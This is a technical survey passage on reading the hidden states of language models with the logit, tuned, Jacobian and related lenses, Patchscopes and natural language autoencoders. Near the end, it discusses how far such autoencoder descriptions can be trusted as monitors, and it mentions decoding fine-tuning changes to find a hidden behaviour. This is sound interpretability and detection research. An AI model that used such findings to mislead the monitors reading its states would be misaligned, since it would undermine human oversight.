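The evidence for the lens is better in the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state from a question about sentiment, with the answers "positive" and "negative", and patched it into the same layer while Pythia-6.9B was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still chose one of the letters A to D after a patch in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in later layers. Although the patching experiment did not use the lens, the depth at which the answers changed closely matched the depth at which the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top.

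Training a lens can also make meaningless vectors look meaningful. Belrose and colleagues decoded directions from the weights of a small Pythia model into lists of words and scored how similar the words in each list were. Switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens raised the score from 0.075 to 0.124 for one set of attention weights. It also raised the score from 0.070 to 0.116 for randomly shuffled weights, so most of the apparent gain in readability came from the lens.

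### When predicting the output is the goal

Researchers sometimes want a lens that reports the coming answer early. Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens with the model's real next-token distribution, and the tuned lens matched it best at every depth. Their own method, the Jacobian lens, matched it worst, and was further from it than even the logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", because their lens is meant to show what a state represents. Pettyjohn and colleagues consider the two kinds of lens complementary. A low KL divergence from the output is good evidence that a lens predicts the output, but poor evidence that it shows the intermediate steps.

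The clearest case is early exit, where the model skips its remaining layers once a readout at an intermediate layer is confident enough. Anyone using early exit needs the token that the full model would have produced, and it doesn't matter whether "Mars" was visible at an intermediate layer.

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a related method at the same time as the tuned lens. They collected pairs of hidden states from two layers of the same run and used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts the later state from the earlier one:

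$$\min_A \sum_s \big\|A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)}\big\|^2$$

This takes much less computing than training on KL divergence, and it can connect any two layers, not only an intermediate layer and the last. Maps from the hidden layers of the largest GPT-2 to its last layer, fitted on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, recovered the model's top token more often than direct decoding did, by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to the 44th of 48. In an early-exit test on a 24-layer GPT-2 that aimed to match the full model's top token 95 per cent of the time, the maps saved 3.3 layers on average, compared with 1.4 for direct decoding. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) made such shortcuts smaller by passing the state through a bottleneck with one hundredth of its dimensions.

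Yom Din and colleagues could not explain why a matrix works so well in place of whole layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) later suggested part of the reason. It found that three quarters of what a layer added to the residual stream was a fixed linear function of the state the layer received, regardless of what the model was about to output.

An affine map can't reproduce the nonlinear computations in later layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* points out that the tuned lens still gives a low score to an attention head that depends on a later MLP to produce the answer. A trained lens can therefore miss information that the model will use, and also report other answers too early.

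Early prediction also affects measurements of when a model settles on an answer. Belrose and colleagues define an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the lens's top token stops changing. On 11 sets of questions, Pythia 12B tended to have learned examples with greater depth later in training, and on eight of those sets the correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. Prediction depth may therefore be a useful measure of difficulty, but it is a doubtful measure of when the model settles on an answer, because the lens's top token can stop changing at "red" while the model is still computing "Mars".

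### Making readability a training goal

All these translations decode a model that has already been trained. Another approach is to train the model so that its internal states are easier to read. Some early-exit methods already change the training, though they do it for speed. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trains 12-layer models with 125 million parameters to be more readable.

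In these models, each internal unit computes values between 0 and 1 that indicate whether some feature is present. The MLPs combine two such values, $a$ and $b$, into $ab$, which is high when both features are present, and $a(1-b)$, which is high when the first is present and the second is absent. A value of 0.5 would be hard to interpret, so training adds a penalty of $v(1-v)$ for each value $v$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5.

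The penalty alone did not work. Its average over many inputs, for a value with mean $\mu$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v)$$

A unit that is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A unit stuck at 1 also has a penalty of zero, and the second kind was easier to reach in training. Only 2 per cent of the MLP values became useful detectors. The model also got worse at predicting the last word of a passage, with its perplexity on that test rising from 153 to 240.

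Oskin fixed this by adding a second penalty for any value that varies too little across inputs. The share of useful detectors rose to 25 per cent and perplexity fell to 144. When each unit could learn how closely to behave like an ordinary unit, the share rose to 78 per cent, and Oskin reports that quality was about the same as a conventional model's.

Even then, the logit lens could decode the outputs of only 38.7 per cent of the MLP units into a nameable category, because the training restricts what a unit responds to but not what it outputs. When Oskin earlier tried to force attention heads to write directly in vocabulary terms, the heads collapsed to a fixed output that reflected overall word frequencies and ignored the context. The tuned lens's bias term is a similar shortcut, because both objectives reward a match with likely words, and a constant that favours common words is an easy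 way to improve the match.

Even Oskin's most readable model needed a tuned lens in its middle layers, where the lens raised decoding accuracy from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. The model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The logit lens showed the computation behind this only from layer 9, but the tuned lens put "worst" among the top five words for an MLP output at layer 3, and "opposite" first at layer 5. Oskin interprets "opposite" as the model computing an antonym. That may be right, but a lens trained to predict the next token might also give "opposite" just because "it was the opposite" is a natural continuation.

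In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin avoids trained lenses because "a fitted explainer is a second model", which people then have to understand as well. When readability is a training goal, a high readability score is weaker evidence that a model is easy to understand, because training may have raised the score in some other way. The score can mislead even without such a goal. Oskin trained eight copies of a conventional model that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Three trained badly and predicted text worse than the rest, yet they scored higher on how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that activate it (40.7 to 49.2, compared with 33.6 to 38.4 for the other five). Oskin therefore always reports this score together with a measure of how much variety the model's early layers retain.

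## The Jacobian lens: reading a state by its average effect on later words

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses one matrix per layer, like the tuned lens, but the matrix is not trained to predict the model's output. Researchers calculate it by measuring how small changes to a hidden state affect what the model computes afterwards.

### From a small change to a matrix

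Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at that position. Attention also carries it to later positions, where it alters the final states too. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles its effects, and the effects of separate changes add up. A table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix can then describe the whole relationship. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final state per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the earlier state.

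Every pair of positions in every text has its own Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average them over the starting positions $t$, over the positions $t'$ at or after $t$, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The lens multiplies a hidden state by this average and then applies the model's usual output step:

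$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the logit lens.

For a small example, take two tokens with the output vectors (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "Mars", leave out the normalisation, and let the hidden state be (1, 0). The logit lens gives "red" a score of 1 and "Mars" a score of 0, so it reads "red". But suppose this layer represents Mars along the first coordinate and the later layers move it to the second:

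$$J_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_\ell\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores are now 0 for "red" and 1 for "Mars", so the Jacobian lens gives "Mars" for the same state. Multiplying a token's row of the unembedding by $J_\ell$ also gives the token's direction at layer $\ell$. For "Mars" this direction is (1, 0), which represents "red" at the output.

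Most of the computation goes into calculating the matrix, after which each reading takes only one matrix multiplication. A backward pass, the procedure used in training to calculate derivatives, gives the derivatives of one output number with respect to every hidden state in the run. Each text therefore requires one backward pass per dimension of the state, and the same passes cover all layers. For a model with 1,600 dimensions, such as the largest GPT-2, 1,000 texts would take 1.6 million backward passes, and ten texts would take 16,000.

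The published code differs slightly from the formula. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each text because their states have unusual statistics. If all texts have the same length, the sum is a constant multiple of the average over all pairs of positions, and the normalisation cancels the constant.

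Researchers also have to choose where to measure the effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured it at the second-to-last layer rather than the last. Including the last layer sometimes added meaningless tokens to the readings, perhaps because that layer mainly adjusts next-token probabilities. The choice only slightly changed how many intermediate concepts the lens recovered.

### Why the average matters

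A Jacobian from a single context reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and how the concept is used in that context. Suppose a small push along the Mars direction always raises the score of "Mars" by 0.5. It also raises "red" by 1 in a question about the planet's colour, "Phobos" by 1 in a passage about moons, and "war" by 1 in a passage about Roman gods. "Mars" ranks second in each context but first in the average of the three, with 0.5 compared to 0.33 for each of the other words.

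A single text provides many contexts. Skipping the first 16 positions of a 128-token text still leaves more than 6,000 pairs of positions. This may partly explain why the lens needs so few texts.

Because the average includes later positions, the state makes a word at the top of the list more likely to appear at some point in the model's output, though not necessarily next. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". It switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the last few layers.

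Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, gives another example, the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier research suggests that a model retrieves facts about Jordan when it processes his name, before later words determine which facts are relevant. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but likely to appear a little later. The logit lens interprets a state as a prediction of the next word, so it is less likely to show "basketball" at that position.

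Nanda concludes that this explains most of the Jacobian lens's lead in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, where versions limited to the effect on the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a smaller role for later positions in Qwen3-8B. They counted how often an intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens, across all layers and positions. The full lens averaged 18.7, a version using only effects on the same position averaged 17.1, and one using only effects on later positions averaged 15.0. Their model and scoring differ from Gurnee and colleagues', so the two findings do not directly conflict.

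### Recovering known intermediate concepts

To compare lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts, each with intermediate concepts they knew in advance. The multihop set has questions that take two steps to answer, such as identifying Mars and then its color, red. The multilingual set tests whether an English word appears while the model works in another language. The order-of-operations set uses arithmetic such as (3 + 4) × 2, which requires computing 7 first. The other three sets contain misspelled words, passages that suggest a concept without naming it, and unfinished rhyming couplets for which the model may already represent a rhyme word.

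For each prompt, they chose one token position and looked for the concept in the readings there. They counted a concept as recovered at $k$ if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. If four concepts have best ranks of 1, 3, 12 and 400, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@10 is 0.5 and pass@100 is 0.75.

To get a single number, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) used the same prompt sets with $k$ from 1 to 100. Over that range, the lens would score about 0.56 on the four concepts in the example.

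The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the multihop questions and the passages that only suggest a concept, and substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing from the suggestive passages or the couplets. In both sets, the token after the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to show the concept. The Jacobian lens beat both others even when averaged over only ten texts, and increasing the number to 1,000 improved its scores modestly.

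Counting a hit at any layer is a generous criterion, because a lens that listed words related to the prompt's topic would get some hits even if the model never used those concepts. Chance alone would rarely produce a hit. If a lens ranked 50,000 tokens at random at each of 25 layers, a given word would reach the top ten in at least one layer about 0.5 per cent of the time. The number of layers read also affects the count. Wang and Reid measured how many words from a list stayed readable later in the text, again counting a hit at any layer. For one model, the average rose from 0.3 to 7.5 words when they read all 63 available layers instead of a small selection.

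Computing pass@k also requires knowing which word to look for. Someone exploring an unfamiliar prompt sees ten or more words at each of many layers and positions, and pass@k does not measure how many of them are irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues do have some evidence that the model uses the lens's directions, since erasing them on multihop questions changed the output about twice as much as erasing the other lenses' directions.

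### Results on other models

Anthropic invited Nanda to review the work publicly and provided an advance draft. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts and wrote new prompts suited to that model. The results on multilingual prompts and misspellings replicated. Scores on the suggestive passages looked poor, but Nanda counted this test as a success because it accepted only one word per passage and related words often ranked high. In the multihop questions, replacing the final answer's direction worked better than replacing the intermediate concept's. Nanda attributes this to the questions being easy and using closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

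The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda suggests that experimental error or the model's weaker abilities may be the cause, but the review doesn't establish which. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated, but the support for reading intermediate concepts is uneven. Two of the six sets clearly succeeded, and the result for a third set depends on a judgement made by inspecting examples.

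Wang and Reid's results also vary by model. In Pythia-2.8B, a lens built from 1,000 Wikipedia texts recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses. In Nemotron-3.5, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on only one of the six sets.

They also studied Mamba-2, which has no attention and carries information forward in a recurrent state that it updates at every token. A Jacobian lens on its residual stream scored 0.48 on multihop questions but only 0.06 on suggestive passages and 0.03 on poetry. A lens built for the recurrent state scored 0.24 on suggestive passages and 0.10 on poetry, and raised the arithmetic score from 0.46 to 0.80. A poor reading of the residual stream can therefore mean that the model holds the concept elsewhere.

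A self-described beginner got the least favourable result in an independent test on GPT-2 small and medium, which have 124 and 355 million parameters. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. A coding error is unlikely, since the tester checked the derivatives against direct measurements and confirmed that an identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly.

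Much of this failure was predictable. The Jacobian lens is also the worst of the three at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. The tester did not use prompts with known intermediate concepts, and models this small may not carry out many of the steps such prompts require. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

The tester also compared the probabilities that the lenses gave to tokens further ahead in the text, and the Jacobian lens again did worse. This result is harder to dismiss than the first because the measure is closer to the lens's purpose, although a lens can show concepts without giving a good probability to the word three places later. Extreme values at the start of each text may have distorted the average. When the tester skipped the first 32 positions, the typical rank of the correct token in early layers improved from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens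 still did far better. Size alone does not explain the pattern across models, because the Jacobian lens does well on Pythia-2.8B and poorly on the larger Nemotron.

### When the average derivative is the best linear readout

Yan and colleagues explain mathematically what the average Jacobian approximates. Let $f$ be the function that takes a hidden state $h$ to the average of the final states at this and later positions. Linear regression, which Yom Din and colleagues used to map one layer to another, would give the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$, with the slope

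$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The average Jacobian is instead the mean of the local slopes, $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]$. If $p$ is the probability density of the hidden states and they rarely take extreme values, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla\log p(h)^\top\big]$$

When the states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient $\nabla\log p(h)$ equals $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Putting this into the formula turns the right-hand side into $W^*$, so the two matrices are equal, a result known as Stein's lemma.

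A function's average slope can differ from its regression slope. Let $f(h)=h^3$, whose slope at any point is $3h^2$. If $h$ follows a standard Gaussian, both the average slope and the regression slope are 3. If $h$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the straight line through the two points has a slope of 1. The two slopes differ only if the function is curved and the distribution is not Gaussian. Even when they agree, a straight line misses the curvature. Yan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink as the layer being read gets closer to the output. This would help explain why the lens reads early layers badly.

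If the average Jacobian were nearly the same as a regression, however, it should behave much like the trained lenses, and it does not. One reason is that a final state depends on more than one earlier state. Attention brings in states from other positions, and these are correlated with the state being read. Write $c$ for the other states. If everything is Gaussian, regression on $h$ alone gives

$$W^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(c,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

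The first term is the average Jacobian. The second is what $h$ predicts about the final state only because $h$ and $c$ tend to occur together. If the model takes a later word entirely from $c$, the regression slope is nonzero even though the Jacobian is zero.

Nanda describes the difference in similar terms. Regression predicts what the model will represent at the end, given that it now represents basketball, so it picks up related concepts that later layers will add. The Jacobian measures what the model would become more likely to say if it represented basketball very slightly more. Nanda argues that such a tiny change is too small to set off further processing. That can't be the full explanation, because in a question about the colour of Mars even a tiny push towards "Mars" can raise "red". Averaging over contexts is also needed to remove this kind of effect.

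The average gives some pairs of positions far more weight than others. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. In some of these pairs, a position affects itself or a near neighbour. Others involve a position that affects many later ones or is affected by many earlier ones. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20 per cent of pairs, the average score for intermediate concepts rose from 18.7 to 22.1, though the score on multihop questions stayed about the same. Keeping only the strongest 1 per cent lowered the average score to 16.5.

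### Concepts longer than one token

The lens can only give words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues found that "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, which the reader has to put together. In one transcript about blackmail the lens gave only "black" and "ext", and for photosynthesis it gave "phot". Qwen's vocabulary can also help the reader, because it has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia often found the token for "what does it mean" where a sentence was ambiguous.

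Even complete words come as an unordered list. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" cannot tell whether the model is representing the number of a spider's legs or three unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues also could not make sense of the top words at some positions. They do not know whether these words reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognise, and they have not measured how often this happens.

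To read longer words, they built a template lens. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each stop just before one of the words would naturally follow. For each word $w$, they averaged the hidden states at the end of its passages to get $\mu_w$, subtracted the average for all the other words, $\mu$, and corrected for how the states vary:

$$t_w = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

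Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The formula gives the direction that best separates states in which the model is about to output $w$ from the rest. Stein's lemma connects this direction to the Jacobian lens, but the lemma assumes Gaussian states, and hidden states are not exactly Gaussian.

On 126 multihop prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens got much worse as the concept got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length and read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. But because the template lens learns from states that occur just before a word, it sometimes gives the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. A few words appear in many of its readings for no apparent reason. Adding each word to its list takes a few hundred runs of the model,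 and it can't show a word that isn't on the list.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, generate candidate phrases instead of using a fixed list. Their Concept Lens takes first tokens such as "black" from an existing lens and has the model complete them given the original prompt, which might produce "black hole". It then derives a direction for each completed phrase and compares this with the hidden state. On 2,400 prompts and five models, the Concept Lens ranked the right concept among its top ten at some layer in 36.6 per cent of cases, compared with 21.7 per cent for the template lens.

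Most failures happened because the model never proposed the right phrase. When Gong and colleagues added that phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. But the proposals draw on both the prompt and the hidden state. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the model produced the right concept 89.9 per cent of the time. The completed phrase alone is therefore weak evidence of what the state contained, so the method relies on the comparison that follows.

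### Early layers and changes to the backward pass

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these layers may not yet contain concepts the model could put into words, or may contain them in a form the lens can't read. In these layers, the lens's directions for different tokens lie within a small part of the available space, which makes the tokens hard to tell apart.

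Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens*, tested the second explanation by changing how the backward pass calculates the matrix. They suspected that errors build up as derivatives pass back through many layers. Their R-lens treats the normalisation scale and the curved part of each MLP's activation function as constants. It also halves the credit each number receives when an MLP multiplies two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 4, each number times its derivative gives 12, so their combined credit would be 24, twice the actual product. The R-lens gives each of them 6. These changes don't affect the model's output, but the matrix is no longer an exact average of the model's derivatives.

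They checked whether the concept was in the top ten at each layer, then averaged over the layers, so a concept had to stay readable to score well. The R-lens beat the Jacobian lens on every model except the smallest in each of the two architectures tested. The gap was widest for the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In the question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the Jacobian lens never showed it. Used within the Concept Lens, the R-lens raised Gong and colleagues' success rate from 36.6 to 54.5 per cent.

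Blank and colleagues call it "clearly false" that early layers contain nothing for such a lens to find. That seems right for the models they tested. Removing the R-lens's directions from the first half of the layers also reduced accuracy on multihop questions more than removing the Jacobian lens's did, except in two smaller models. But an early "Japan" at the word "sushi" may be only a stored association that the model would retrieve whatever the question was, so it does not show that the model has begun to work out the answer. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers downloadable matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models.

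The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines a similar backward pass with a more selective average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes how it works. At each layer, the method sorts hidden states into eight clusters of similar states and calculates an average Jacobian for each. It then adds these up with weights that can be negative:

$$J^{++}_\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{8}w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

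Ayonrinde and Lindsey fit the weights on labelled tasks so that the lens shows a known intermediate concept. For example, it should show "heart" for a prompt about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. Clusters that give incoherent words get small or negative weights.

This brings back some of the training that the Jacobian lens avoids. A good score on similar questions is weaker evidence for the J++-lens, because its weights were chosen to produce such scores, though eight numbers per layer leave little room to memorise answers. A test on a different task is more informative. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* decoded the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, to find words related to a hidden behaviour. Within single layers, the plain Jacobian lens usually ranked the right words higher than the logit lens did. It rarely did so once the layers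 were combined, because the same unrelated tokens appeared in layer after layer. The J++-lens put a relevant word in the combined top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In one of these, the same words ranked just as high for a control model trained without the hidden behaviour.

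## Using a model to decode its own hidden states

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses map a hidden state to the vocabulary with at most one matrix in between, so they can only produce a list of tokens. A language model can write sentences, and its layers already process hidden states. Several methods therefore insert a hidden state into a second run of a model and read what the model writes next.

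### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues set out the general procedure in *Patchscopes* (2024). A researcher runs a model on a source prompt and saves the hidden state $h_i^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. The second run uses a different text, the target prompt, which contains a placeholder such as "x". When this run reaches layer $\ell^*$, the researcher overwrites the state at the placeholder's position $i^*$:

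$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

The remaining layers then run as usual, and the text the model generates is the readout. The function $f$ can leave the state unchanged, or it can translate between the coordinates of two layers or two models. The target prompt determines what the researcher learns. The researcher can use "The largest city in x" to get one fact, or a prompt that pairs several names with descriptions to get a description.

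In one example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales" and took the hidden state at the last token, "Wales". They inserted it, at the same layer it came from, into a target prompt that listed three other names with short descriptions and ended in "x". With the state from layer 1 or 2, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", and with the state from layer 3, "Country in Europe". The layer 4 state produced a title held by queens, and the layer 5 state produced the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. With the layer 6 state, the model named Diana and gave her dates, her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work. The researchers conclude that the state at "Wales" gradually takes in the earlier words of the name.

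They repeated this with 400 names and compared the results with Wikipedia descriptions. The similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. The method itself may cause the fall, because by the time a state is inserted at layer 10, ten layers have already processed a literal "x", and later positions can still attend to what those layers computed.

The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases of this method in which the target layer is the last one. Only the output step remains after that layer, so the target prompt has no effect on the reading. The logit lens leaves the state unchanged, while the tuned lens applies a trained affine map to it.

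Inserting the state earlier gives the model more layers to process it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this with a target prompt that repeats tokens, of the form "cat → cat; blue → blue; x". In four models, from layer 10 onward, this method recovered the model's own next token more often than the logit lens or an affine map did. They call the affine map a tuned lens, but they fitted it by linear regression, as Yom Din and colleagues did, rather than by minimising KL divergence.

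The Patchscopes paper also compared its method with linear probes at extracting facts from GPT-J-6B. Patchscopes did significantly better on six of twelve tasks, and found a company's chief executive 47.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.0 per cent for the probe. But the scoring was more generous to Patchscopes, whose answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens after insertion at any target layer, while the probe had a single guess. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, so the probes had little training data.

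### Reading several later tokens from one state

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tested whether one hidden state contains the next few tokens, not only the next one. GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They took the hidden state at "in" and inserted it at the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". If the model then writes "New York City", the state must have contained something that leads to all three words.

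They tried four such fixed prompts and a learned one. The learned prompt is ten vectors used in place of token embeddings, trained separately for each layer so that the model's predictions after the insertion matched its original ones. On 1,000 test positions, the learned prompt found the token after next more than 48 per cent of the time at its best layer, compared with 20.1 per cent for a bigram baseline, which predicts each token only from the one before it. Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer.

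The choice of prompt greatly affected accuracy. At layer 14, the fixed prompts were right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than the bigram baseline.

The 48 per cent also depends on teacher forcing. Before testing for "York", Pal and colleagues supplied the correct "New", so the score measures how well the state and "New" together predict "York". The linear models they used for comparison had to predict "York" from the state alone, which exaggerates the learned prompt's advantage. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the results may be worse on ordinary text.

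### Descriptions that must reproduce the state

A fluent description can be wrong, and neither Patchscopes nor Future Lens checks its words against the state they came from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic added such a check in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the state. Training reduces the average squared error between the two:

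$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h_\ell - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h_\ell)$$

Here AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average state. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the description accounts for 70 per cent of the variance. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 60 to 80 per cent.

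The formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each text, and first trained both models on its summaries. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Before any training on reconstruction, the descriptions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance.

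Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture things the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's state. The model then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time. This edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". In a second test, they edited descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model chose odd numbers more often.

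The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Training on reconstruction did not reduce the rate of false claims.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains that training rewards a description for allowing its original state to be reconstructed, but never for ruling out a false alternative. A test on one released autoencoder scored descriptions by how closely the reconstructor could rebuild the original state from them. The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim falsified only 60.2 per cent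 of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. The falsified claims were about the conversation, so anyone can check them. The experiment did not test claims about what the model intends, which are harder to verify.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the false claims in the verbalizer's descriptions. They had a language model check the descriptions, then rewarded the verbalizer for true claims and penalised it for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. They also found that with longer training, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less useful for identifying which mathematical technique the model had used or which period a book came from.

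### Whose knowledge is it?

Vicuna could have given Diana's dates even if the state from layer 6 only identified her, because the model had learned the dates in training. Her name in the output is also uncertain evidence that the state identified her, since a state that represented only "Princess of Wales" might lead the decoder to name the best-known holder of that title. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. The method does guarantee that nothing else from the source prompt reaches the decoder.

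In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LIT, a method that trains the decoder to answer questions about hidden states. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, Llama-3.1-8B decoding its own states averaged 38 per cent with Patchscopes and 64 per cent with LIT. It also scored 64 per cent when given only the original text and the question. The decoders may still have used knowledge from the states, but these questions can't show whether they did.

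Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people, such as their home countries and favourite foods, which the decoder had never seen. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent, and the decoder's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned. When the foods and countries were also invented, both methods scored zero on every question.

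The researchers taught the decoder the facts to find out whether that was all it needed, using a version of the test with at most ten possible answers per question. Patchscopes then averaged 35 per cent and LIT 24 per cent. But the scores were just as high, at 37 and 27 per cent, when the states came from a model that had never learned the facts. The decoder could recall the facts itself, so the state needed to supply only the person's name.

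The zeros are harder to interpret because the decoders may have missed facts in the states, or the states may not have contained those facts in an easily readable form. A linear probe also did poorly on the version with ten possible answers, scoring between 18 and 38 per cent.

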